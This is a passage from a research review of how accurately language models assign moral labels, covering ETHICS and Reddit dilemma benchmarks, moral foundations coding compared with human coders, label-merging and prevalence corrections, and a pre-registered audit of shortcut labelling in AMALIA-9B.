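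Alizadeh and colleagues report that training on the Norm Bank does not eliminate such bias. They ran the test on four newer open models, and the chat versions failed 9.9% of the items on average. Some of these failures may not be moral errors, since a model could read "poor people have the right to own property" as a claim about how the world is. All the models failed less often when the sentence said "should have the right".

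The same study suggests that models no longer need moral training on Delphi's scale. Alizadeh and colleagues gave scenarios without human labels to models trained only to predict text. A search procedure assigned provisional labels and repeatedly revised them. It favoured changes that made each label easier for the model to predict from the others, and it resolved contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. For every model, the final labels matched human labels on at least 81% of 2,024 Norm Bank items.

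On ETHICS commonsense scenarios, the procedure raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% and that of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. The 96% looks too high for a small model, since it equals GPT-4.1's best result. Mistral 7B may have been trained on the published answers, which would make those particular labels easy to predict from one another.

### Cases that divide people

Nearly all the scores so far come from scenarios on which people agree. When people disagree, a good labeller should at least be less confident. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in 2020 with the evenly split Reddit posts they had set aside. They used *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a model is less confident about a randomly chosen disputed post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa-large reached 69%, BERT-large 58% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56%. These weak results are understandable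 because the models had trained only on clear-cut verdicts.

Newer models also do much worse when disputed cases are included. Thomas and colleagues gave four models Reddit dilemmas from Scruples and asked for one of five verdicts: the author is at fault, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or there is too little information. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy was 59% to 66%. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%. Scores are lower than on ETHICS partly because there are five options and partly because the labels are often based on only a few votes.

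Because a single correct answer is a poor target when a community is divided, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared distributions of verdicts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that ETHICS used, along with replies judging whether the poster was in the right or in the wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral account so that models would not recognise the forum and reproduce its users' habits. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewrite still resembled a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% for which it said no every time. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

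For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues queried each model once per human judgement, at a temperature of 1. They then took the difference between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of model runs that labelled it acceptable. If those shares are 60% and 90%, the gap is 0.30.

Across all dilemmas, the GPT models had the smallest average gap of any models used alone, at 0.25, compared with 0.28 for the Claude models. Giving the models an age and a gender to imitate did not reduce the gap, but drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model reduced it to 0.22. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini.

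The models came close to the human distribution when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap between the GPT models and people rose to about 0.34. Where people split evenly, a gap of that size means a model gave the same verdict in about 84 of 100 runs. Some gap is unavoidable with so few judgements, but two random groups of 32 people from an evenly split community would differ by only about 0.10 on average. So the models did not match the spread of opinion, and repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a panel of people.

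However, the gap is not an error rate. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would predict majorities perfectly, but it would still have a gap of 0.40 on every dilemma that split people 60 to 40. Also, people judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten versions. This difference probably explains only a small part of the result, because readers of the two versions gave matching answers to 86–92% of questions about the key facts.

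Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models cited in their explanations. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. The researchers then tried to make the models' verdicts more varied by starting each run with a few values, sampled by how often people mention them on that topic. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3%. The method needs human explanations on similar topics, so it reduces but does not remove the need for human annotators.

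### Scenarios that arrive with the relevant facts picked out

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 66 use a fixed set of cases and 52 score verdicts against some reference answer. Only ten assess whether a verdict is reasonable, regardless of whether it matches the reference. The survey's main criticism is that nearly all the cases leave out morally irrelevant details, so the model has to judge the relevant facts but doesn't have to find them. For example, "I took the cash from a wallet I found in the street" doesn't mention the weather or the traffic. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. By their count, only Jiminy Cricket, which uses long games full of morally neutral events, requires a system to pick out what matters.

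Snoswell and colleagues also object to the reference answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, though they make an exception for extreme cases. This objection applies to datasets that reduce divided opinion to one label, but much less to ETHICS, whose builders removed the disputed cases.

The survey contains no experiments, but its three authors and two colleagues tested the packaging claim in *Discerning What Matters*. They collected answers to 12 vignettes from published studies from lay people and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs on five questions, such as which answer better identified the morally relevant features. On that question, assessors would prefer GPT-4o to the lay answer 58% of the time, based on the fitted scores. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any question.

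Kilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished vignettes. They removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, with implied preference rates of 41%, 45% and 47% respectively. The other three models did not differ significantly from lay people.

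The effects behind what the researchers call a striking reversal are modest and have several possible explanations. The new vignettes were noisier and more neutrally worded as well as unfamiliar, so the experiment cannot separate memorisation from distraction. The researchers also chose the best of several lay answers for each vignette, so those answers were not typical. The assessors often disagreed. On average, 73% sided with the majority on a given comparison, while random choices would have produced a little over 60%. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people, which raises doubts about whether the assessors could recognise expertise.

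Assessors judged how well each answer combined its reasons into a clear moral conclusion, which is the measure most relevant to labelling. No model did significantly worse than lay people on this measure in either experiment.

A follow-up with newer models is more encouraging. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write vignettes and selected 1,000 of them. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 itself, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories, asked again, and measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated vignettes. These additions often changed how many features a model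 listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

This test measures stability, not correctness. A model that missed the same important fact both times would pass, and so would one that gave the same generic list every time, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Similarity between unrelated cases is also a weak baseline, because two lists could easily exceed it and still differ on the one feature that decides the verdict.

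How much the packaging objection matters depends on the text being labeled. A psychologist with thousands of one-sentence descriptions of conduct already has packaged scenarios, and the ETHICS scores are good evidence that current models can label the clear-cut ones. Someone looking for wrongdoing in chat logs or game transcripts needs a model to detect that something morally relevant has happened, and a high ETHICS score is little evidence that it will.

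## Tests against human coding of moral foundations

In these tests, a model reads a tweet, comment or news passage and marks which of the five moral foundations, if any, the text expresses. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) report in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* that most coders found no moral content in about 63% of the comments, so a large part of the task is detecting whether a text has moral content at all.

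The model does not have to judge whether the writer is right. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deliberately limits its tool to scoring whether a foundation is relevant. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the moral evaluation of actions as a separate line of research.

### A Bayesian comparison with human coders

The best results for prompted models come from Skorski and Landowska, who tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts from the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora. Their short prompt avoided wording that might push a model to mark more or fewer texts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no noticeable difference.

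Because coders often disagreed, the researchers used a version of the *Dawid-Skene model*, which estimates the true labels and each coder's error rates together. Each coder has one rate of missing texts that express a foundation and another of wrongly marking texts that don't. The researchers could have calculated these rates from the true labels, or used the rates to calculate how likely each text is to express the foundation, but they knew neither. They therefore had a computer search for the combination of labels and error rates that best explains all the answers, starting from a weak assumption that coders are right more often than wrong.

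The probability that a text's true label is *k* is proportional to π*ₖ* × θ₁*ₖ* × θ₂*ₖ* × …, with one θ for each coder. Here π*ₖ* is the share of all texts whose true label is *k*, and each θ is the probability that the coder would give the label they gave if the true label were *k*.

Suppose 10% of texts express loyalty, and three coders each miss half of those and wrongly mark 5% of the rest. If one coder marks a text and the other two don't, the product for "expresses loyalty" is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, and the product for "does not" is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406. The probability that the text expresses loyalty is therefore 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406), or 24%. If two of the three had marked it, the probability would be 85%.

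By this standard, the models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. Counting each model on each foundation in each corpus, they did so in 38 of 45 comparisons. On average, they missed 19.4% of the texts that express a foundation, compared with 52.7% for people, and wrongly marked 16.1% of the other texts, compared with 10.1%. Averaging the published rates over foundations shows how the corpora differ:

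| Corpus | Missed by models | Missed by people | Wrongly marked by models | Wrongly marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Twitter | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| News | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

Averaged over all the texts, the models' rate of wrong marks is slightly higher than people's, as Skorski and Landowska say. But the crowd workers who coded the news passages raise the human average. On the tweets and Reddit comments, which trained coders labeled, the models wrongly marked more than twice as many texts as the coders did.

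The ranking also depends on the measure, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts that express a foundation and texts that don't, however rare the foundation is. This favours annotators who apply the label readily. At the average error rates, balanced accuracy is about 82% for models and 69% for people. If only 5% of texts express the foundation, people have the higher plain accuracy, at 88% compared with 84% for models.

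More seriously, the researchers included each model as an additional coder when they inferred the true labels. In the loyalty example, suppose the text is also marked by a model that misses 20% of texts that express loyalty and wrongly marks 16% of those that don't. The two products become 0.0100 and 0.0065, and the probability that the text expresses loyalty rises from 24% to 61%. The model's own answer has changed the inferred label from no to yes, so the model is scored as correct. This matters most for the news passages, where the model's answer is often combined with only one person's.

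Bulla and colleagues avoided this circularity. They set aside one coder of the Reddit comments at a time, treated the majority view of the others as the truth, and scored both that coder and the models against it. On comments about everyday life, GPT-4 did somewhat better than the coders, with an average *F1* score of 0.66 to their 0.59. F1 combines *precision* (the share of an annotator's marks that are right) and *recall* (the share of positives that the annotator finds). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

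The models' advantage over individual coders is probably real, at least for some foundations. One explanation, from Bulla and colleagues, is that GPT-4 comes closer to a group's average judgement than a typical member does. A model could do this without being any better at recognising morality, because a person's individual habits count as errors when the rest of the group sets the standard.

The models lose this advantage when they judge whether a text has any moral content. In the Bayesian evaluation, the three models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles on tweets and between the 14th and 57th on Reddit comments. In Bulla and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 0.81 and the coders 0.84. A model used to filter out non-moral text first can therefore be expected to do roughly as well as an ordinary coder, or somewhat worse.

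Skorski and Landowska believe that people overlook moral content that models detect. They had an expert review selected posts on which a model marked far more foundations than the coders had, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. Because the posts were hand-picked and only one expert reviewed them, this doesn't show how often the models are right. In one of the posts, a commenter called a therapist's breach of confidence immoral and extremely disrespectful. No coder marked a foundation, but Claude marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the commenter treats confidentiality as sacred. The coders do seem to have missed something, but five foundations is a lot for this complaint. It might fit better under *thin morality*, the Reddit corpus's label for moral judgements that don't clearly appeal to any foundation.

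Refusals can also distort such comparisons. In a side experiment, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. Such tweets probably express moral condemnation more often than most, so leaving them out would change both the error rates and the apparent mix of foundations. For the three main models, refusals affected less than 1% of texts.

### How the rule for merging labels changes the result

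Earlier the same year, the same two researchers had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that models systematically miss moral content. They merged the coders' answers with an inclusive rule, under which a text expresses a foundation if any coder marked it. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Reddit corpus, so the model is the same in each half of this table:

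| Foundation | Missed, any-coder rule | Missed, inferred labels | Wrongly marked, any-coder rule | Wrongly marked, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% | 14.4% | 17.2% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 19.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.5% |

The average miss rate is 52% under one method and 10% under the other. Differences in the prompts may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. When the researchers added instructions meant to make the models find more, Sonnet 4's average miss rate fell only to 44%, and its rate of wrong marks rose from 14% to 20%.

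The merging rule alone could produce a gap of this size. If the three coders in the loyalty example make their errors independently, at least one of them will mark loyalty in 21.6% of texts, although it is truly present in only 10%. Most of those marks will be mistakes, so a perfect annotator would appear to miss 59% of the positives. Under a majority rule, only 5.7% of texts would count as positive. The perfect annotator would appear to miss 12% of these, but half of its marks would count as wrong. Its F1 score would be about 0.55 under the any-coder rule and 0.64 under the majority rule, so scores in this range may be better than they look.

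This calculation assumes that a lone mark is usually a mistake, but it might come from a coder who reads the text differently. There is some evidence that coders differ in consistent ways. If lone marks were random slips, knowing who made them would not help a classifier, but modelling individual coders has helped in two studies. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) added a layer to a classifier that learns how each coder of the Twitter corpus interprets moral content, which improved accuracy by an average of 10.2% over a fine-tuned BERT. Trager and colleagues found only modest gains from a similar approach on Reddit, mostly for coders who often departed from the majority.

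The Dawid-Skene model can allow for a coder who applies labels more often than the others, but it assumes that coders err independently. Coders who trained together from one manual may well overlook the same texts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges share a hidden influence, a merging rule that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible rule however many judges there are. This is also a reason to be cautious about replacing a panel of people with several language models, since the models have learned from much of the same text.

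### Fine-tuned encoders and the effect of size

In a later version of their paper, Trager and colleagues also tested two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Both performed far worse than BERT, a much older kind of system. BERT is an *encoder*, a small model that turns a text into numbers from which a classifier can predict labels. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on coded comments, but at first they only prompted the larger models, with or without five solved examples.

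With the best prompt for each foundation, the better of the two prompted models reached an F1 of 0.44 for care, 0.25 for authority and 0.21 for purity. BERT scored 0.62, 0.40 and 0.51. Fine-tuning Llama on the same comments raised its scores to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.31, which closed much of the gap with BERT on care and authority but less on purity.

All these models were scored against the same labels, which Trager and colleagues merged by majority vote with ties counting as positive, so the merging rule can't explain why the prompted models did so badly. Bulla and colleagues also used majority labels for the Reddit corpus, though they dropped about half the comments in the two sections they used, partly to remove uncertain answers. Model size explains part of the prompted models' poor results. With the better of two prompts, Llama-2 7B scored 0.30, Llama-3 70B 0.45 and GPT-4 0.55. But Mistral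 7B, which is no larger than Llama-2 7B, scored 0.43, so how a model was trained also matters.

Fine-tuned encoders also beat the larger models in *The Moral Gap*. On the Reddit corpus, DeBERTa, a newer encoder, had F1 scores of 0.44 to 0.71 across the foundations, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4. Part of this advantage comes from training on labels merged with the same any-coder rule as the test labels. This taught DeBERTa to mark freely, whereas Claude had to guess how weak a signal should count. DeBERTa gives each text a score, so the researchers could vary how freely it marked. At a given rate of wrong marks, it generally missed fewer positives than the prompted models did, so learning the test's labeling rule doesn't explain the whole advantage.

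Much of DeBERTa's advantage over Claude depends on having training examples from the same source. When DeBERTa had no Reddit comments in its training data, its F1 for care on Reddit fell from 0.71 to 0.62, about the same as Claude's 0.61. For loyalty it fell from 0.54 to 0.39, just below Claude's 0.40. Trager and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained BERT on tweets and tested it on Reddit, where it scored 0.43 for care.

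### Prompt design and unfamiliar texts

Bulla and colleagues compared a single prompt with a two-step version, in which the model first checked whether a text had any moral content and, if it did, then identified which foundations it expressed. The two-step version raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.50 to 0.48. Mistral 7B gained the most, from 0.24 to 0.43. Providing twelve solved examples also raised the score of Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral, from 0.43 to 0.48.

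Earlier researchers had often asked a model about each moral foundation in a separate query. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3 about all five at once improved F1 on the Reddit corpus by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Adding definitions, solved examples, word lists or a request for reasons brought no significant further improvement.

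To find out why, the researchers went back to separate queries but told the model which of the other four foundations it had already found in the text. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the model uses each label as a clue to the others. Doing so improves accuracy, but it could also exaggerate the connections between foundations, which would be a problem for a psychologist studying, for example, whether people who invoke loyalty also tend to invoke authority.

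Chen and colleagues then tested the combined prompt on kinds of text that the fine-tuned classifiers had not trained on. They mainly compared it with Mformer, a set of encoders fine-tuned on the tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. A year later, *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) added CHARM, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 30% of the training texts in the same three corpora and on a smaller set of tweets in which people had highlighted the words that justified each label. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen text with the foundation higher than a randomly chosen text without it.

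| Kind of text | Combined prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | Mformer | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Both fine-tuned systems beat the prompt on the three kinds of text they were trained on. On the other four, the prompt beats Mformer and roughly matches CHARM, except on the vignettes, where it does much better than both. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but training on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on unfamiliar texts. Even after 30,000 examples, the prompt was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons.

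CHARM's results also show how much training can make up for small size. CHARM is about as large as the models that did badly in Trager and colleagues' tests, yet Fu and Rizoiu report that it had a higher AUROC than a prompted 32-billion-parameter model on every dataset they tried.

The vignettes are the closest of these texts to the scenarios that researchers label for moral valence. They are 132 short descriptions of someone violating a moral foundation, written by psychologists to be clear. A prompted model seems the better choice for material like this, and a fine-tuned classifier for large collections of posts that resemble its training data. These comparisons use a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better than the one in the table, though researchers would need to test that.

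### Estimating how common a foundation is

Researchers often want to know a foundation's *prevalence*, or how common it is in a collection of texts. For rare foundations, the share of texts that the model marks can badly misestimate prevalence, even if the model is accurate.

If 50 of 1,000 texts express a foundation, the average error rates from the Bayesian evaluation imply that a model finds 40 of them and wrongly marks 153 others. It marks about 19% of all texts, and about 21% of its marks are right. A typical human coder finds 24 and wrongly marks 96, which is 12% of all texts, with 20% of the marks right. Since the true prevalence is 5%, the model overstates it almost fourfold and the human coder more than twofold.

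A prevalence of 5% is realistic. By majority vote, the share of Reddit comments expressing each foundation ranges from 2% for purity to 13% for care, even though Trager and colleagues oversampled comments that were likely to be moral. At 5% prevalence and with the trained Reddit coders' error rates, about 31% of a coder's marks would be right, compared with 21% of a model's. A single mark from a model is therefore weaker evidence than one from a trained coder, although the model finds far more of the positives.

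The share of texts that an annotator marks as positive is *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true prevalence, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of negative texts wrongly marked as positive. When *p* is small, the second term is the larger one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one text in a thousand is positive, an annotator with 90% recall that wrongly marks one in a thousand negative texts overstates the prevalence by 90%.

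If *r* and *f* are known, the *Rogan-Gladen correction* recovers the true figure by subtracting *f* from the marked share and dividing by *r* − *f*. In the example, that is (0.193 − 0.161) / (0.806 − 0.161), or 5%. But the correction is very sensitive to *f*, the rate of wrong marks. Using 14.1% instead of 16.1% would raise the estimate to about 8%, and using 18.1% would lower it to about 2%.

A correct total also doesn't show that the individual labels are correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same percentage as in the human labels. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the rest as hateful, and the two kinds of error canceled out. On a collection with a different share of hateful tweets, the same error rates would have given the wrong total.

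Comparisons between groups are less sensitive to coding errors, provided the error rates are the same in both groups. The *f* terms then mostly cancel, and the errors multiply the true difference by *r* − *f*, which is about 0.65 for the models and 0.37 for people. If 10% of one party's posts express loyalty and 5% of another's do, the model will show a gap of 3.2 points and a typical coder one of 1.9. Models are better for this purpose because they preserve more of the difference. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes the standard correction, dividing the observed effect by the estimated shrinkage factor.

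Researchers usually estimate the error rates for these corrections from a sample that people have coded by hand. If a typical coder misses half the texts that express a foundation, one coder's answers will give poor estimates. Several people then need to code each text, and the corrected prevalence will still depend on the rule for combining their answers.

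## Tests of whether labels are given for the right reasons

A model that labels every angry comment mentioning a president as being about authority may match human labels well in one collection and badly in another. If 90 of every 100 such comments in a collection judge the president as a leader, 90% of the model's authority labels will match the human labels. In a collection where only 30 of every 100 do, 70% will be wrong, and nobody could predict this from the model's score on the first collection.

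*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) calls such a rule a shortcut and collects examples from other labelling tasks. In one study, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Some of their agreement came from both mistakenly treating negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

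Current models can also give labels that are true but unsupported by the text. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who share a name with one of 995 public figures, and told three models to label only what each text stated or clearly implied. When a text contradicted what the models knew about the celebrity, they always followed the text. When a text didn't mention the person's work, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had an invented name. Of the labels it supplied from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have missed nearly all of these unsupported labels.

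Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect. These were not moral labels, but a model assigning moral labels could plausibly treat a notorious politician's name the same way, and a researcher could easily run the same check there.

### Splitting authority into clauses

In July 2026, Pita published an audit that tries to detect shortcuts in moral labelling. It tests AMALIA-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model funded by Portugal and released that month. Pita pre-registered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and success criteria before any model labelled the main test texts, so that the results could not influence either.

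The material is 748 comments from the Reddit corpus, with duplicate rows removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote the comments in colloquial European Portuguese, and a second model and human readers checked the results. Exactly half the comments express a concern with authority, according to a majority vote of the original coders.

Each model labelled the comments in two ways. In the first, it received the whole definition of authority in a single prompt and answered yes or no. In the second, it answered narrower questions, or *clauses*, in separate queries and quoted the words that supported each answer. Four of the clauses determine the label:

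| Clause | Question |
|---|---|
| D | Does the text refer to someone in authority or to the social order? |
| A1 | Does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order, for example by urging people to obey or resist? |
| A2 | Does it judge a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy? |
| A3 | Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values? |

A fixed rule combines the answers and labels the comment as being about authority if **(D and (A1 or A2)) or A3** is true, so mentioning a president is never enough. Three further clauses cover equality, proportionality and loyalty, which share some of authority's vocabulary. These clauses help diagnose errors but don't affect the label.

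One invented comment reads, "The president was on television again tonight while my landlord threw a family with a newborn into the street. It makes me sick." D is yes because the comment mentions a president. A1, A2 and A3 are no because the anger is about the eviction. The rule gives (yes and (no or no)) or no, so the comment is not about authority. If the writer had added "A man who allows this isn't fit to lead", A2 and the label would both become yes. A model that relied on angry mentions of presidents would have labeled both versions as about authority.

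Pita scores both methods against the human labels using F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct marks, FP wrong marks and FN missed positives. The *recovery gap* is the F1 of the single prompt minus the F1 of the clauses. A large gap means the model matches people better with the single prompt than by applying the definition one step at a time, which suggests that something other than the definition is helping it. Using thresholds set in advance, Pita calls a gap of 0.10 or more "open" and one below 0.05 "closed".

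### What the audit found

On all 748 comments, the gap was large for AMALIA and almost disappeared for the largest model:

| Model | Instructions | F1, single prompt | F1, clauses | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA-9B | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA-9B | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

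Pita had used 300 of these comments in a pilot study, so the pre-registered test covers only the other 448, which no model had yet labelled. On those comments, AMALIA's gap was 0.358 with Portuguese instructions (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434) and 0.436 with English ones (0.358 to 0.511). Both intervals are well above zero. Pita had also predicted a smaller gap with Portuguese instructions, but the difference of 0.078 was too uncertain to meet the registered criterion.

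Half of the comments are positive, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA beats that by four points with Portuguese instructions and falls just short of it with English ones. This makes it less impressive that AMALIA's single-prompt score is within six points of the scores of models eight to thirteen times its size, a comparison Pita emphasises.

To find out what AMALIA was responding to, Pita examined 46 of the 448 comments that it had marked under Portuguese instructions but that no human coder had marked. Pita attributed 36 of these marks (78%) to surface cues. In 14 cases the cue was general moral outrage, in 10 the mere presence of an authority figure, and in 8 a concern with equality that resembled a concern with authority. The other four had no identifiable cue. The remaining ten marks seemed defensible.

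Another language model, Claude Fable 5, did this analysis. It read each comment twice without seeing the human labels, once with instructions to be charitable and once with instructions to be sceptical, and a third reading settled disagreements. The first two readings agreed only 63% of the time. On the 25 errors where they agreed, they attributed 88% to surface cues, a higher share than across all the errors, so the third reading did not create the result. But two readings by one model can make the same mistakes.

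The 78% also depends on which comments were chosen. No coder had seen authority in any of the 46, so a reader would expect most of the marks to rest on something else, whichever annotator had made them. The breakdown by cue is more informative than the total, but it covers only errors, so it doesn't show how many of AMALIA's correct marks rested on the same cues.

### Shortcuts or trouble with split prompts

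A small model might be bad at answering the clauses. D is the broadest question and should be the easiest, since police, parents, God and laws all count. Under Portuguese instructions, AMALIA answered yes to D for only 17.9% of the 448 comments, although about half of the 448 express a concern with authority. Even if every comment that got a yes were positive and the rule marked them all, recall would be about 36% and F1 about 0.53. Only A3, which doesn't depend on D, could raise those limits. Much of the gap therefore comes from wrong answers to a basic question.

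This makes the gap poor evidence of how AMALIA answers the single prompt. Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory, but a model could use the right considerations when it reads a whole definition and still mishandle the individual clauses. Pita accepts that the clauses may be too fine for a model of this size. Adapting them to AMALIA would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't try this. The study does show that AMALIA can't justify its labels clause by clause. In 54% of the errors that Claude examined, the supporting quotations were at best partly grounded in the comment.

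GPT-OSS's small gap on the Portuguese versions shows that the clauses still work in translation, but it is not a new test of the clauses themselves. Pita had already revised the prompts and clauses over seven rounds using the English labels. GPT-OSS was one of the two best annotators in that earlier study, with a gap of zero on the English originals of these comments.

The recovery gap also compares overall scores rather than individual answers. If the single prompt found one half of the positives and the clauses found the other half, the gap would be zero even though the two methods never marked the same comment. As Pita says, a closed gap shows that a model can apply the definition, but not that it does so when it answers the single prompt.

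Critics might also object that the researcher who writes the clauses decides what counts as valid. Pita replies that a bad set of clauses could be detected, for example because it would produce a large gap. But a weak model also produces a large gap, so this defence works only if at least one model does well with the clauses. GPT-OSS does, so the comparison with it matters more than AMALIA's result alone.

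The audit covers one concept in one collection of Reddit comments, and the coders disagreed about most of the positives. Still, GPT-OSS lost less than three points of F1 when it used the clauses, which suggests that a researcher with a model of that quality could use them to produce the labels. Anyone who doubted a label could then check which answer decided it and which words the model had quoted.

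### Comparing models' reasons with people's

Other studies ask annotators for their reasons along with their labels. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* did this for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the five parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human label on 88–89% of items. For three of the parts, people and models also chose reasons from fixed lists. When they could choose several, the study measured overlap as the number of reasons both annotators chose divided by the number either chose. The table shows this overlap in the first two rows and simple agreement in the last two. The last column also includes four smaller open models.

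| Type of reason | Two people | Two of the three leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles, everyday scenarios | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Moral principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a claim of justice is reasonable or not | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Models' reasons overlap little with people's, as the study stresses, but people's reasons don't overlap much with one another's either. On moral principles, two people differ almost as much as a person and a model do. The close resemblance among the leading models is more striking. A researcher who asked several of them for reasons would see far more consensus than exists among people.

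The reasons models choose also differ systematically from people's. Across all the excuses, models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time, while people most often chose "irrelevant". One item asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is that the car is stolen. The three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people did so because it was irrelevant to the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Models seem to respond to whatever is morally charged in a scene, even when the question is about something else. Both reasons lead to the same label here, but this tendency could produce a wrong label when someone does something innocent in a scene that contains a crime.

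*MFTCXplain* (2025) found larger differences in hateful posts in English, Persian, Portuguese and Italian, where models' justifications for their labels often diverged from those of expert annotators. It tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o.

A reason would be more credible if a model gave it consistently. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3, the same 90 vignettes in five separate sessions. Each vignette describes a violation of one moral foundation. The models rated how wrong the act was and justified the rating in one sentence. The researchers set out to measure how repeatable these explanations were, but their reliability coefficients compare the ratings, so they don't show whether a model gave the same reason twice.

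Oliver and colleagues used software to identify the moral foundation invoked in each justification. Depending on the model, 62% to 76% of justifications matched the foundation that the vignette was written to violate. The range was 69% to 90% for care but only 22% to 40% for sanctity. The models may have explained sanctity violations in terms of harm or disrespect, or the software may have missed justifications that expressed sanctity in unfamiliar words. It started from a list of keywords and then learned from sentences in which those keywords had already given the intended answer.

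### Whether stated reasons fit the verdict

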